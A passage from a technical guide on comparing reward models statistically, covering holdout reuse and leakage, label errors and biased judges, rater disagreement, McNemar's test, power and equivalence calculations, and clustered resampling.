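The harm from opening the labels a second time depends largely on whether the first result influenced what came next. Mania and colleagues describe two cases for k models and n test examples. If someone fixes all the models in advance, the largest error among their measured accuracies is on the order of √(log k/n). If each new model can depend on earlier results, the error can reach the order of √(k/n). Going from 20 models to 2,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.6 and the second by ten, though the second is a worst case that ordinary development seems not to reach.

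Formal work on this problem began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to show how reusing a holdout set can give misleading results. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label that was in effect a coin flip. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 of these that were most strongly correlated in the training set. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

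Each attribute that passed the check correlated slightly with the holdout labels by chance, and the classifier combined 500 of these chance correlations. A reward-model developer runs a similar risk by reading the contexts where a model lost, adjusting the training data to fix them, and testing again on the same contexts. Lists of wins and losses increase this risk more than a single accuracy figure does, because they reveal much more about the labels.

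Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. When the analyst asks for, say, a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training and holdout sets. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with some noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. In the simulation this prevented the overfitting, and in a second version, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

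The threshold in those simulations was four percentage points, which is far too coarse for comparing reward models that differ by one point. The paper's formal guarantee would require over 100 million holdout examples to keep 100 answers within one point of the truth with 95% confidence, though Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the constants in their proof for direct use.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions. Its leaderboard publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this works because the leaderboard only has to track the best model so far, not the accuracy of every model. That is enough for a competition, but a comparison on disagreements needs the counts b and c, which the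 leaderboard doesn't publish.

For most reward-model teams, setting aside several test sets and opening one at a time is more practical, but it makes each comparison less precise. With 3,000 labelled contexts and d = 20%, the standard error of a small accuracy gap is about 0.8 points if the team uses all the contexts at once, and 1.4 points in each round if it divides them into three rounds of 1,000.

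### How recent work protects its test data

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses leakage mainly by using new prompts. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people put to chatbots and agreed to share through a project called WildChat. The team cut some 3,000 prompts to 1,865 by hand and with filters. It also checked them for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations of language models. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect responses, so random guessing scores 25%.

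| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Basis for the reference judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | WildChat users | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | WildChat users, with an added constraint | Programs check the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | WildChat users | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
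| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset | Rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | WildChat users | Incorrect responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the team | Manual check |

The responses come from 20 models and human writers. This variety matters when two reward models have different base models, because Malik and colleagues found that a reward model tends to rank its own base model's responses higher than other reward models do.

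The new prompts protected well against leakage when the benchmark came out. But the overlap check covered language model evaluations, not reward model training datasets, which leaves the 450 safety prompts more exposed than the rest. Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models. For each combination of base model and training data, they report the one that scored highest on the benchmark across settings and random seeds. Those scores will be somewhat too high, for the same reason as the score of the best of the 20 checkpoints. Now that the prompts are public, other developers can also tune on them, as *Beyond Rubrics* did.

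Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had to work with existing public data. They study how well reward models select responses from a pool that covers many prompts, and some of their methods involve choosing a model or fitting an adjustment to its scores. They divided the prompts into two folds with a fixed random seed, made these choices on one fold and measured the results on the other, then combined the held-out results. No choice was evaluated on the prompts used to make it. For RoSE, a collection of news summaries with human assessments, they settled every choice on a validation panel before evaluating the 500 test articles once. Using the test data only once gives stronger protection, because with folds someone can still look at the combined result and try another method.

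*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which compares ways of combining the scores of several reward models, has the most elaborate split. Its general design fits the score scaling on data kept apart from search, training and final evaluation. Otherwise, they argue, the scaling could absorb part of the effect under study. For their main comparison, they split 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into 120 for fitting the combination rules, 80 for estimating the error of the combined scores, and 120 for the final test. They named all six rules in advance and chose every setting without access to the test problems.

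Dividing the data this carefully left little for each purpose. Only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct response among the 32 candidates, and no rule did detectably better or worse than a plain average at selecting correct responses. The 80 problems in the middle portion were far too few for a useful error guarantee, which would have needed about 100,000 pairs of responses. Because GSM8K is public, locking the test problems also could not undo any earlier exposure of the reward models to them.

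### When untouched data come from the wrong source

A team can follow the whole protocol and still pick the worse model if the evaluation contexts differ from those the model will score in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Leakage and tuning to the benchmark may explain part of this correlation, since many developers aimed for high RewardBench scores.

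They are a less likely explanation for the results of Malik and colleagues, whose prompts were mostly new. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy when their base model came from a different line of models than the policy. Results were also worse when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

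The evaluation prompts should resemble the ones the reward model will be used on, and the responses should come from the policy it will score. That policy changes during training, and in the 2023 seed experiment reward models disagreed more as it changed. An untouched test set from six months ago can still miss the disagreements that matter now if its responses come from the policy as it was then.

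## Deciding which reward model was right

A wrong reference judgment doesn't affect the accuracy gap when both reward models make the same choice, but when they disagree, it credits the model that chose worse. A team that doubts its labels can therefore relabel only the disagreements and still estimate the gap fairly, as long as it relabels all of them or a random sample.

### Sources of reference judgments

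Existing preference labels cost nothing extra. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models the same question and vote for the better response. The votes come from 6,120 people, so no one person's taste dominates. But each pair has only one vote, so careless votes are hard to identify.

New human ratings cost more, but the team decides what raters see, how many people rate each pair, and whether raters can call a tie. It can also hide from them which reward model chose which response. Some pairs will still be hard to judge, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes many that even trained annotators could not confidently decide.

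Some tasks have answers that a program can check. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also includes 2,555 prompts of this kind, on subjects like mathematics and coding, with 32 responses to each from a single language model. These checks don't depend on anyone's taste or attention, but they measure only correctness. If two reward models choose different correct solutions, the check records a draw even when one solution is much easier to follow.

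Language-model judges can label any pair cheaply, and they often agree. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) derived preference pairs from one judge's ratings of 2,400 responses, then had three other judges rate the same responses. The new ratings favored the same response in 91.7% of the pairs and the opposite response in 1.2%.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, however. In a pilot study with 90 items, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that two frontier models from different companies agreed with a κ of 0.60 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The two human raters, one of them a professional annotation team, agreed with a κ of only 0.17. The models may have agreed because both understood the task well or because both made the same mistakes, and the human labels were too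 inconsistent to determine which.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the options. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, gave language models two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of presentations but in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so its answer changed with the order on about 46% of pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. These pairs were harder than average because the team had removed those that some models found easy, and a human check suggested that about 14% were not valid. Still, running a judge in both orders is sensible, and a changed verdict can be counted as a tie or the pair sent to a person.

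### Are disagreements harder to label?

Labels are probably less reliable on examples where two reward models disagree. The models are more likely to disagree when the responses are close in quality, and people find those pairs hard too. When there are only two responses, each disagreement also means that one model contradicts the label, and researchers commonly look for labelling mistakes in such cases. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which tests how well language models infer characteristics of a speaker from text, oversampled cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the original label. This was done to collect more ambiguous and possibly mislabelled examples, which people then labelled again.

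Nobody appears to have directly measured how often labels are wrong on examples where two reward models disagree. The nearest evidence comes from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model samples many scores for each response, so its certainty about a pair can be measured by how often the samples favour one response over the other. On pairs testing helpfulness, the model agreed with the label 80.8% of the time. Dropping the 30% of pairs where it was least certain raised this to 88.1%, which implies about 64% agreement on the dropped pairs. A second reward model might well choose differently on many of those pairs. But the 64% reflects the model's errors as well as label errors, so we can't infer from it how common label errors are.

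A team can check how reliable its own labels are by having people rate a random sample of discordant and concordant contexts without seeing the original labels. If the new ratings differ from the original labels much more often on the discordant contexts, the original labels are less reliable there.

### Random errors

Suppose a fraction e of the labels on discordant contexts is wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with the models. A's choice can match the label because A chose better and the label is correct, which has probability w(1 − e). It can also match because A chose worse and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − w)e. Adding these gives

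observed win share = e + (1 − 2e)w.

When e = 0.30, a model that wins a share w = 0.70 of the disagreements appears to win only 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.58 of them. The observed accuracy gap also shrinks, to 1 − 2e = 0.40 times its true size.

If the team knows e, it can recover w by reversing the formula, but this also magnifies the sampling error. The last column shows how many labels the team would need to estimate w as precisely as it could with perfect labels.

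| Share of labels that are wrong (e) | Observed win share when w is 70% | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 62% | 3.1 times |
| 30% | 58% | 7.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 30 times |

Error rates in the middle of the table are realistic. Annotators agree only about 63% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a figure that *Diffusion Reward Models* quotes from earlier work. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, about 25% of labels would be wrong.

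As long as e is below one half, random errors pull w towards 50% but not past it, so on average they shrink a lead but don't reverse it.

### Errors that favour one model

Errors can also depend on which model chose better. Let q_A be the chance that the label is correct when A's choice is better, and q_B the chance that it is correct when B's is. Then

observed win share = q_A · w + (1 − q_B)(1 − w).

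This formula is standard for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. When q_A and q_B both equal 1 − e, it reduces to the formula for random errors. But suppose the models are equally good, so w = 0.50, and the judge is right 90% of the time when A chose better and 70% when B did. The observed share favoring A is then 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. More labels from the same judge would narrow the confidence interval around 0.60 without correcting the bias.

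A bias toward long responses can easily skew the judge's mistakes toward one reward model. If reward model A and the judge both overrate long responses, A will usually choose the longer one when the models disagree, and many of the judge's mistakes will favour A. Human raters who prefer long answers would introduce the same bias.

A shared origin can have a similar effect. In the 2023 seed experiment, reward models from the same pretraining run shared some of their errors, so one of them would have been a poor judge between another model from that run and a model from a different run. The same concern applies to a language-model judge that supplied preference labels for one candidate's training data or has the same base model as one candidate. Even a judge with no known connection to either candidate, such as the Claude model that decides the contests in the maximum discrepancy competition,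 can have preferences that happen to match one candidate's.

With enough human labels, a team can estimate q_A and q_B and correct for them, but it should not borrow the estimates from another comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowing them can go badly wrong. Two judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler measured each judge by J, its accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on incorrect answers, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

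| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, so the difference can't come only from the Gemma judge being related to the model it was marking. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler also simulated a true difference of five points between two models. When the judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw verdicts.

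The human labels used to check the judge should therefore come from contexts where the two reward models disagree. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each model, which here means estimating q_A and q_B rather than one overall accuracy.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A team can estimate d very precisely from a large set of unlabelled contexts. Suppose d = 0.10 and people label 200 discordant contexts, drawn at random, of which A wins 120. Then w = 0.60, and treating d as known,

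accuracy gap = 0.10 × (2 × 0.60 − 1) = 2 points,

standard error = 2 × 0.10 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.7 points.

If the team drew contexts at random from the whole set, it would need about 2,100 labels for the same precision, because the models would agree on nine out of ten contexts. The saving is larger when the models disagree less often. The 200 labels don't determine either model's accuracy, since they are as consistent with accuracies of 92% and 90% as with 52% and 50%.

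A team can supplement the 200 human labels with thousands of cheap verdicts from a judge, but whether this helps depends on the method. Suppose the judge has the error rates from the example above, 90% and 70%. If the team uses the human labels only to estimate q_A and q_B, then corrects the judge's win share, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points even with unlimited verdicts, which is larger than the standard error from the human labels alone.

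PPI++, a method Fiedler also tests, makes better use of the same data. It starts with the win share in the human labels and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's win share on all the discordant contexts and on the 200 that people labelled. The adjustment corrects for an unusually easy or hard sample, and PPI++ uses the fraction that gives the smallest error. In this example, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. The simpler correction is useful when the human labels come from a different set of contexts, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

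### When there is no single right answer

The label-error formula treats every preference for the worse response as a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at individual raters' judgments in two preference datasets and found that many of their disagreements were reasonable. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the team set aside pairs where raters had only slight preferences or saw a tie. The team read samples of the diverging pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one. The amount of detail in a response was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%.

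One of the prompts asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53, and people might reasonably disagree about which is better. A reward model has to rank every pair, even when both responses are equally good.

Taking a majority vote hides how divided the raters were, which can change which model wins. Suppose reward models A and B disagree on 100 contexts. On 60 of them, 55% of people prefer A's choice, and on the other 40, 90% prefer B's. By majority vote, A wins 60% of the disagreements. But the average share of people who prefer A's choice is 0.60 × 55% + 0.40 × 10%, or 37%, so people prefer B's choices more often overall.

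With one rater per context, the observed win share would also be about 37%, not 60%. Someone who treated the majority preference as the truth would mistake the difference for labelling error in B's favour, even though every rater answered honestly. The team should therefore decide in advance whether it wants the model that wins most contexts or the one that satisfies most people.

Votes alone can't show why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous judgments where raters must choose one of two responses. A split of 50 to 50 can arise in three very different ways:

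- Nobody has a stable preference, and each person's answer changes from one occasion to the next.
- Half the people always prefer the first response, and the other half always prefer the second.
- Everyone thinks the responses are tied, but has to pick one.

More votes of the same kind can't separate these cases, because all three produce the same votes. Adding a tie option identifies the third, and asking the same people twice separates the first two, since people with lasting preferences will repeat their answers. Saravanan and colleagues score a certain preference for the first response as +1 and for the second as −1. They show that the variance in lasting preferences between people is then twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If different people disagree 40% of the time and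 the same person changes their answer 15% of the time, the variance is 0.50, half its maximum.

The theorem assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make preferences look more stable than they are. Two people may also differ consistently because they read the instructions differently, rather than because they hold different values. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeated pairs for each comparison. No reward-model team will collect that many for one context, but it could estimate the average across all the examples where its models disagree with far fewer.

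### How many raters?

With a fixed number of ratings, a team can cover many contexts once or fewer contexts several times. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to human ratings of content such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations, then used it to compare two artificial models of different quality. For each metric, they looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably detect the difference between the models.

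For measuring accuracy against the most common rating, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five real datasets. The exception was a set of job-related tweets with twelve possible labels. For comparing the full distribution of people's answers, the best number of raters per item ranged from 40 to 240. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for measuring accuracy and more raters per item for comparing distributions. They say that studies of the range of opinion often need over ten raters per item.

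The discordant win share is closer to the first case, and a simple calculation supports the same advice. Suppose w = 0.60, each rater is wrong 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. After correcting for label error, rating 600 contexts once each gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points for w. Rating 200 contexts three times each and using the majority label gives 6.2 points. The majority vote reduces the error rate per label from 30% to about 22%, but that isn't enough to make up for having fewer contexts.

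This advice has limits. If a test set contains only 200 disagreements, then once each has a rating, any extra ratings must go to the same items. The correction also depends on how often raters disagree, which can't be measured with one rating per item. Pandita and colleagues did not confirm their results with newly collected ratings, and their simulator treated raters on different items as unrelated. In practice a small group often rates everything, so its shared tastes don't average out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated separate groups working on separate batches, and the best number of raters for one measure on the toxicity data rose from 9 to 20.

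### A labelling procedure

Three raters per context is a reasonable compromise for most teams. It is enough to measure disagreement and catch careless mistakes without using up the budget on a few pairs.

1. Run a small pilot and measure how often raters agree. If they barely beat chance, rewrite the instructions before going further.
2. Draw the discordant contexts at random and mix in some concordant ones, so that the team can compare how often raters disagree on each.
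3. Show the prompt and the two responses in random order. Hide the scores, the original label and which model chose which response.
4. Let raters answer that the responses are equally good. Record "can't tell" separately, since it may mean that the rater lacks the knowledge to judge.
5. Have three people rate each context independently, and give each of them a few contexts again some weeks later.
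6. Send conflicts to an experienced adjudicator who also works blind. The adjudicator should correct misread prompts and factual mistakes, but leave differences of taste as they are. A random sample of unanimous contexts should get the same check, since three people can miss the same error.
7. Report wins, losses and ties, along with the individual votes.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images as well as text, also used three raters and a tie option. It excluded pairs when most raters chose a tie or all three gave different answers. That suits a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but a comparison of disagreements has to include ties in the total. If A wins 90 of 200 discordant contexts, B wins 60 and 50 are ties, dropping the ties raises the estimated gap from 1.5 points to 2 when d = 0.10.

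## Testing whether the difference is more than chance

Splits of 30 to 10 and 210 to 190 both put model A one percentage point ahead on 2,000 contexts, but chance is much less likely to produce the first. If the two models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one on a context that only one gets right, so A's wins behave like heads in tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 30 or more heads in 40 tosses is about 1 in 900, while the probability of 210 or more in 400 is about 1 in 6.

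McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, turns this into a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally accurate. With m = b + c and k the smaller of b and c, the exact two-sided version is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. (If b = c, then p is 1.) For larger counts, a good approximation comes from comparing

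(b − c)² / (b + c)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where any value above 3.84 has a p-value below .05. The statistic is 400/40 = 10 for the first split and 400/400 = 1 for the second.

The test excludes contexts where the models choose different wrong answers, so d in the formulas below means (b + c)/n. The test also assumes the labels are correct, so a biased judge can produce a very small p-value in favor of the worse model.

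### Which version to use

The exact and approximate versions of the test can give p-values on opposite sides of .05. For the close HellaSwag pair, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, Kotawala reports raw counts of 295 to 249, which give an approximate p-value of .049 and an exact one of .054.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs each. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact test's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, and this strictness makes it miss real differences. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and stayed below 5% in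 every scenario. For a 30 to 10 split, it lowers p from .0022 to .0015. The choice of version rarely matters, and when it does, the evidence is borderline, but a team should still choose before it counts the wins.

### An interval for the gap

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. For that, score each context +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy gap is the average of these scores, and its standard error is

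√[(d − gap²) / n].

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

| | 30 to 10 | 210 to 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate p-value | .0016 | .32 |
| Exact p-value | .0022 | .34 |
| Accuracy gap, 95% interval | 0.4 to 1.6 points | −1.0 to 3.0 points |
| Discordant win share (w), 95% interval | 60% to 86% | 48% to 57% |

The standard error of the difference in accuracy should come from the paired results, because both models answered the same questions. It is 0.3 points for the first split and 1.0 for the second. A common mistake is to compute an error bar for each model's accuracy and combine the two as if the models had answered different questions, which gives 1.4 points for both splits. In the first split, a clear lead of 30 to 10 would then look like noise, with a p-value of about .5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing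 "free" because it needs no extra data, only the two models' results on each question.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

A result of p = .32 does not show that A and B are interchangeable, because almost any two models would look "not significantly different" on a small enough test set. The interval for that split includes both a three-point lead for A and a one-point lead for B, and a developer would probably care about a three-point lead.

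To claim that two models are equivalent, a team has to choose a margin in advance, the largest difference it would ignore, and then show that the true gap is smaller. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the standard method, two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the margin is ±2 points. The 90% interval for a 210-to-190 split runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the team can't conclude either that the models differ or that they are equivalent. The interval for a 30-to-10 split runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, so those two models are detectably different but still equivalent for this team's purposes.

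If the true gap is zero, the number of contexts needed for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin M is

n ≈ 8.6 × d / M².

With d = 20%, a two-point margin requires about 4,300 contexts, and a one-point margin requires four times as many. Any real gap between the models raises these numbers.

Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also compared two ways of compressing a Qwen model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, averaging over five runs. The accuracies were 0.58 points apart, but exactly one of the two versions was right on 17.7% of problems. At that rate of disagreement, a claim of equivalence within two points needs about 3,800 problems by the formula above. Singh's figure is 2,730, but it allows for the interval crossing only one end of the margin, so it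 would give about a 60% chance of success rather than the intended 80%.

Proving that two models are equivalent in accuracy wouldn't show that they are interchangeable. In public records of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found 145 with exactly equal accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models were right about different items.

### How many contexts are enough?

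The chance that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and 80% is the usual target. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of contexts needed is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / gap²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the first number coming from the 5% level and the second from the 80% power. The same formula run backwards gives the smallest gap that a test set of a given size can reliably detect, 2.8 × √(d/n).

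| Discordance rate (d) | Contexts needed to detect a one-point gap | Smallest gap that 2,000 contexts can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,570 | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 7,850 | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 15,700 | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 23,500 | 3.4 points |
| 42% (independent errors at 70% accuracy) | 33,000 | 4.1 points |

The last row also applies when a team tests each model on its own separate sample, which would take about 33,000 contexts per model. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing video frames on 200 questions, with 18 wins for one and 17 for the other, and calculates that the comparison could have reliably detected only gaps of 8.3 points or more. Smaller gaps can still be statistically significant, but less than 80% of the time.

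Power analyses for language tasks have included the agreement rate since at least *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), but developers still tend to judge a test set by its size alone. When the contexts are cheap and the labels are expensive, it is more useful to count disagreements. Substituting d(2w − 1) for the gap shows that the test needs about

7.85 / (2w − 1)²

contexts that exactly one model gets right. That is 31 if A wins 75% of them, 196 if it wins 60%, and 785 if it wins 55%. The first figure agrees well with an exact calculation in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, which puts the requirement for a three-to-one split at about 30.

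If the gap is fixed, a higher d makes it harder to detect, because the same net lead has to stand out among more coin tosses, but if w is fixed, a higher d makes the lead easier to detect, because the same test set yields more tosses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derive both results in *When LLMs get significantly worse* and show with an example why d can't replace a test. They ran two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. One version differed from the original in correctness on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy. The other differed on 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, with a p-value of about .00002. Their test is one-sided because they were looking only for losses. A team choosing between two candidates should normally use the two-sided version.

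### Close pairs on public leaderboards

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to two sets of public results. The first covers five open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which makes 40 pairs. The second covers the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, each compared with the one just below it. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions are needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power and compared that with the number in the benchmark.

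The benchmark was too small to show that the difference was more than chance for 11 of the 40 pairs, and for 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro. Among the 40 pairs, it was too small for every gap of two points or less and large enough for every gap above five points. Five of the pairs show how much the required size varies.

| Pair | Only first / only second right | Gap | Questions available | Questions needed |
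|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande: Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3 8B | 121 / 120 | 0.08 points | 1,267 | 2.4 million |
| HellaSwag: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B | 295 / 249 | 0.46 points | 10,042 | 20,255 |
| ARC-Challenge: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B | 100 / 78 | 1.88 points | 1,172 | 3,375 |
| MMLU-Pro: ranks 1 and 2 | 253 / 111 | 1.18 points | 12,032 | 1,697 |
| MMLU-Pro: ranks 5 and 6 | 1,680 / 1,454 | 1.88 points | 12,032 | 5,787 |

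On Winogrande, a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, the models differed in correctness on 241 questions and one of them led by a single question. A leaderboard would still rank one above the other. (The 2.4 million is not a realistic budget. It just means that the data contain no sign of a difference.)

The two MMLU-Pro rows show the effect of d in real data. The gap between ranks 5 and 6 is larger than the gap between ranks 1 and 2, but detecting it would take more than three times as many questions. The top two models come from the same model family and differed in correctness on only 3% of questions, compared with 26% for the other pair.

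These results come from language models answering questions, not reward models choosing responses. The arithmetic still applies because it needs only a right or wrong result for each model on each item, but the counts don't show how often reward models disagree. Kotawala acknowledges that the requirement at the observed gap adds no evidence beyond the p-value. It restates the same result against a stricter standard, which the HellaSwag pair misses by a factor of two even though its difference is significant under one version of the test. For planning, a team should use the smallest gap that would change its decision in the formula, not the gap it observed.

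### Contexts that are not independent

The coin-toss argument assumes that each context is a separate toss, which is often untrue of preference data. For example, if A overrates the worst of four ranked responses to a prompt, that single mistake can make it get three of the prompt's six pairs wrong.

The usual measure of how much correlation within prompts inflates the variance is the design effect, 1 + (s − 1) × ρ. Here s is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their +1, 0 and −1 scores. With six pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so 600 pairs carry as much information as 240 independent ones. A p-value of .01 calculated as if the pairs were independent would be about .10 after correction.

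Miller measured the effect on single models' scores. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled when Miller allowed for the shared passages. Miller's formula for the gap between two models amounts to subtracting the average gap from each context's score, summing the results within each prompt, squaring those sums, adding the squares, taking the square root, and dividing by n.

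Rankings from the same person can form a cluster too. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tunes a text encoder to rank a statement that matches a participant's preferences above one that doesn't. McNemar's test on the individual rankings found a significant improvement in each of four small groups of participants, but a test on the participants' average accuracies did not. The paper attributes this to the small number of participants, which may be right, since the improvement was clear across all 442 participants in eleven groups. But a few people with many rankings each could also have produced the four significant results.

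### Ten wins from one mistake

Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, trained Connect Four players based on a Qwen language model, some with reward only for the outcome of the game and some with additional reward for individual moves. They used three training seeds and had each kind of player play 180 matched games. The outcome-only players won 75 games and the others won 65. In ten matched pairs only one kind of player won, and each time it was the outcome-only player. A split of 10 to 0 has an exact p-value of .002.

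All ten pairs came from one seed and repeated the same sequence of moves, so the test counted one mistake ten times. In each, after the same 18 moves, the player with additional reward tried to play in a full column until it ran out of attempts. The software then made a legal move on its behalf that missed an immediate win.

Correcting for multiple tests raised the p-value only to .004, but as Luan and colleagues point out, no correction of this kind can fix dependence between the games. Treating each training seed as one observation gives p = 1, because the outcome-only player did better on one seed and the players tied on two. Luan and colleagues then trained seven more seeds. Each player did better on two of these, and they tied on the other three.

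A team choosing between two finished reward models can treat the prompts as the sample, but to claim that one training recipe is better than another, it needs several models from each recipe, trained with different seeds. Scoring 200 prompts with five seeds does not give 1,000 independent observations. A sign test across k seeds can't give a two-sided p-value below 2^(1−k), so getting below .05 takes at least six seeds that all favor the same recipe. Singh found that random choices like these can change the result of a comparison. In five of eight comparisons between two compression methods, changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate them reversed which method came out ahead.

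### Resampling by prompt

The bootstrap handles several contexts per prompt without any new formulas.

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep all the contexts that belong to each drawn prompt, including those on which the models agree.
3. Recompute the accuracy gap.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

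If the range excludes zero, the lead is significant at roughly the 5% level. The method also works for graded labels, with the quality gap in place of the accuracy gap. It needs a reasonable number of prompts, since a dozen is too few to estimate how much prompts vary. A team that wants to keep McNemar's test can instead choose one pair per prompt at random, but this discards data.

Prompts may also be related by subject. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, the number of neighbouring pairs with too little data rose from four to six out of nine. The number of questions needed to distinguish the models ranked 4 and 5, which were 6.6 points apart, rose from 433 to 13,621 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. These figures are rough because there are so few subjects. Grouping by difficulty instead left all nine pairs short of data. Clustering by subject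 makes sense if the reward model will be used on subjects that are missing from the test set. If the mix of subjects will stay the same, clustering by prompt is enough.

### Many models, many categories

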